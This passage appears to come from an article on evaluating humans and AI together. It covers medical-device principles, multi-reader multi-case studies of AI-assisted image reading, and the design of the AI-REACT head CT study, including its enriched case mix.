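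Joint testing is best established in medicine. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. The principles do not set out a test procedure, but the usual one is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of images with and without the software. The COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes such studies as the established step before deployment, and sets out a project to develop guidance on their design and agree on which outcomes to measure.

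Some of these studies make all three comparisons. The plan for *Artificial Intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* includes at least 30 readers and 135 head scans, as well as a test of the software alone. Critical findings appear in 82 of the scans, so the results may be as hard to apply to ordinary shifts as those from the breast-screening experiment with added cancers.
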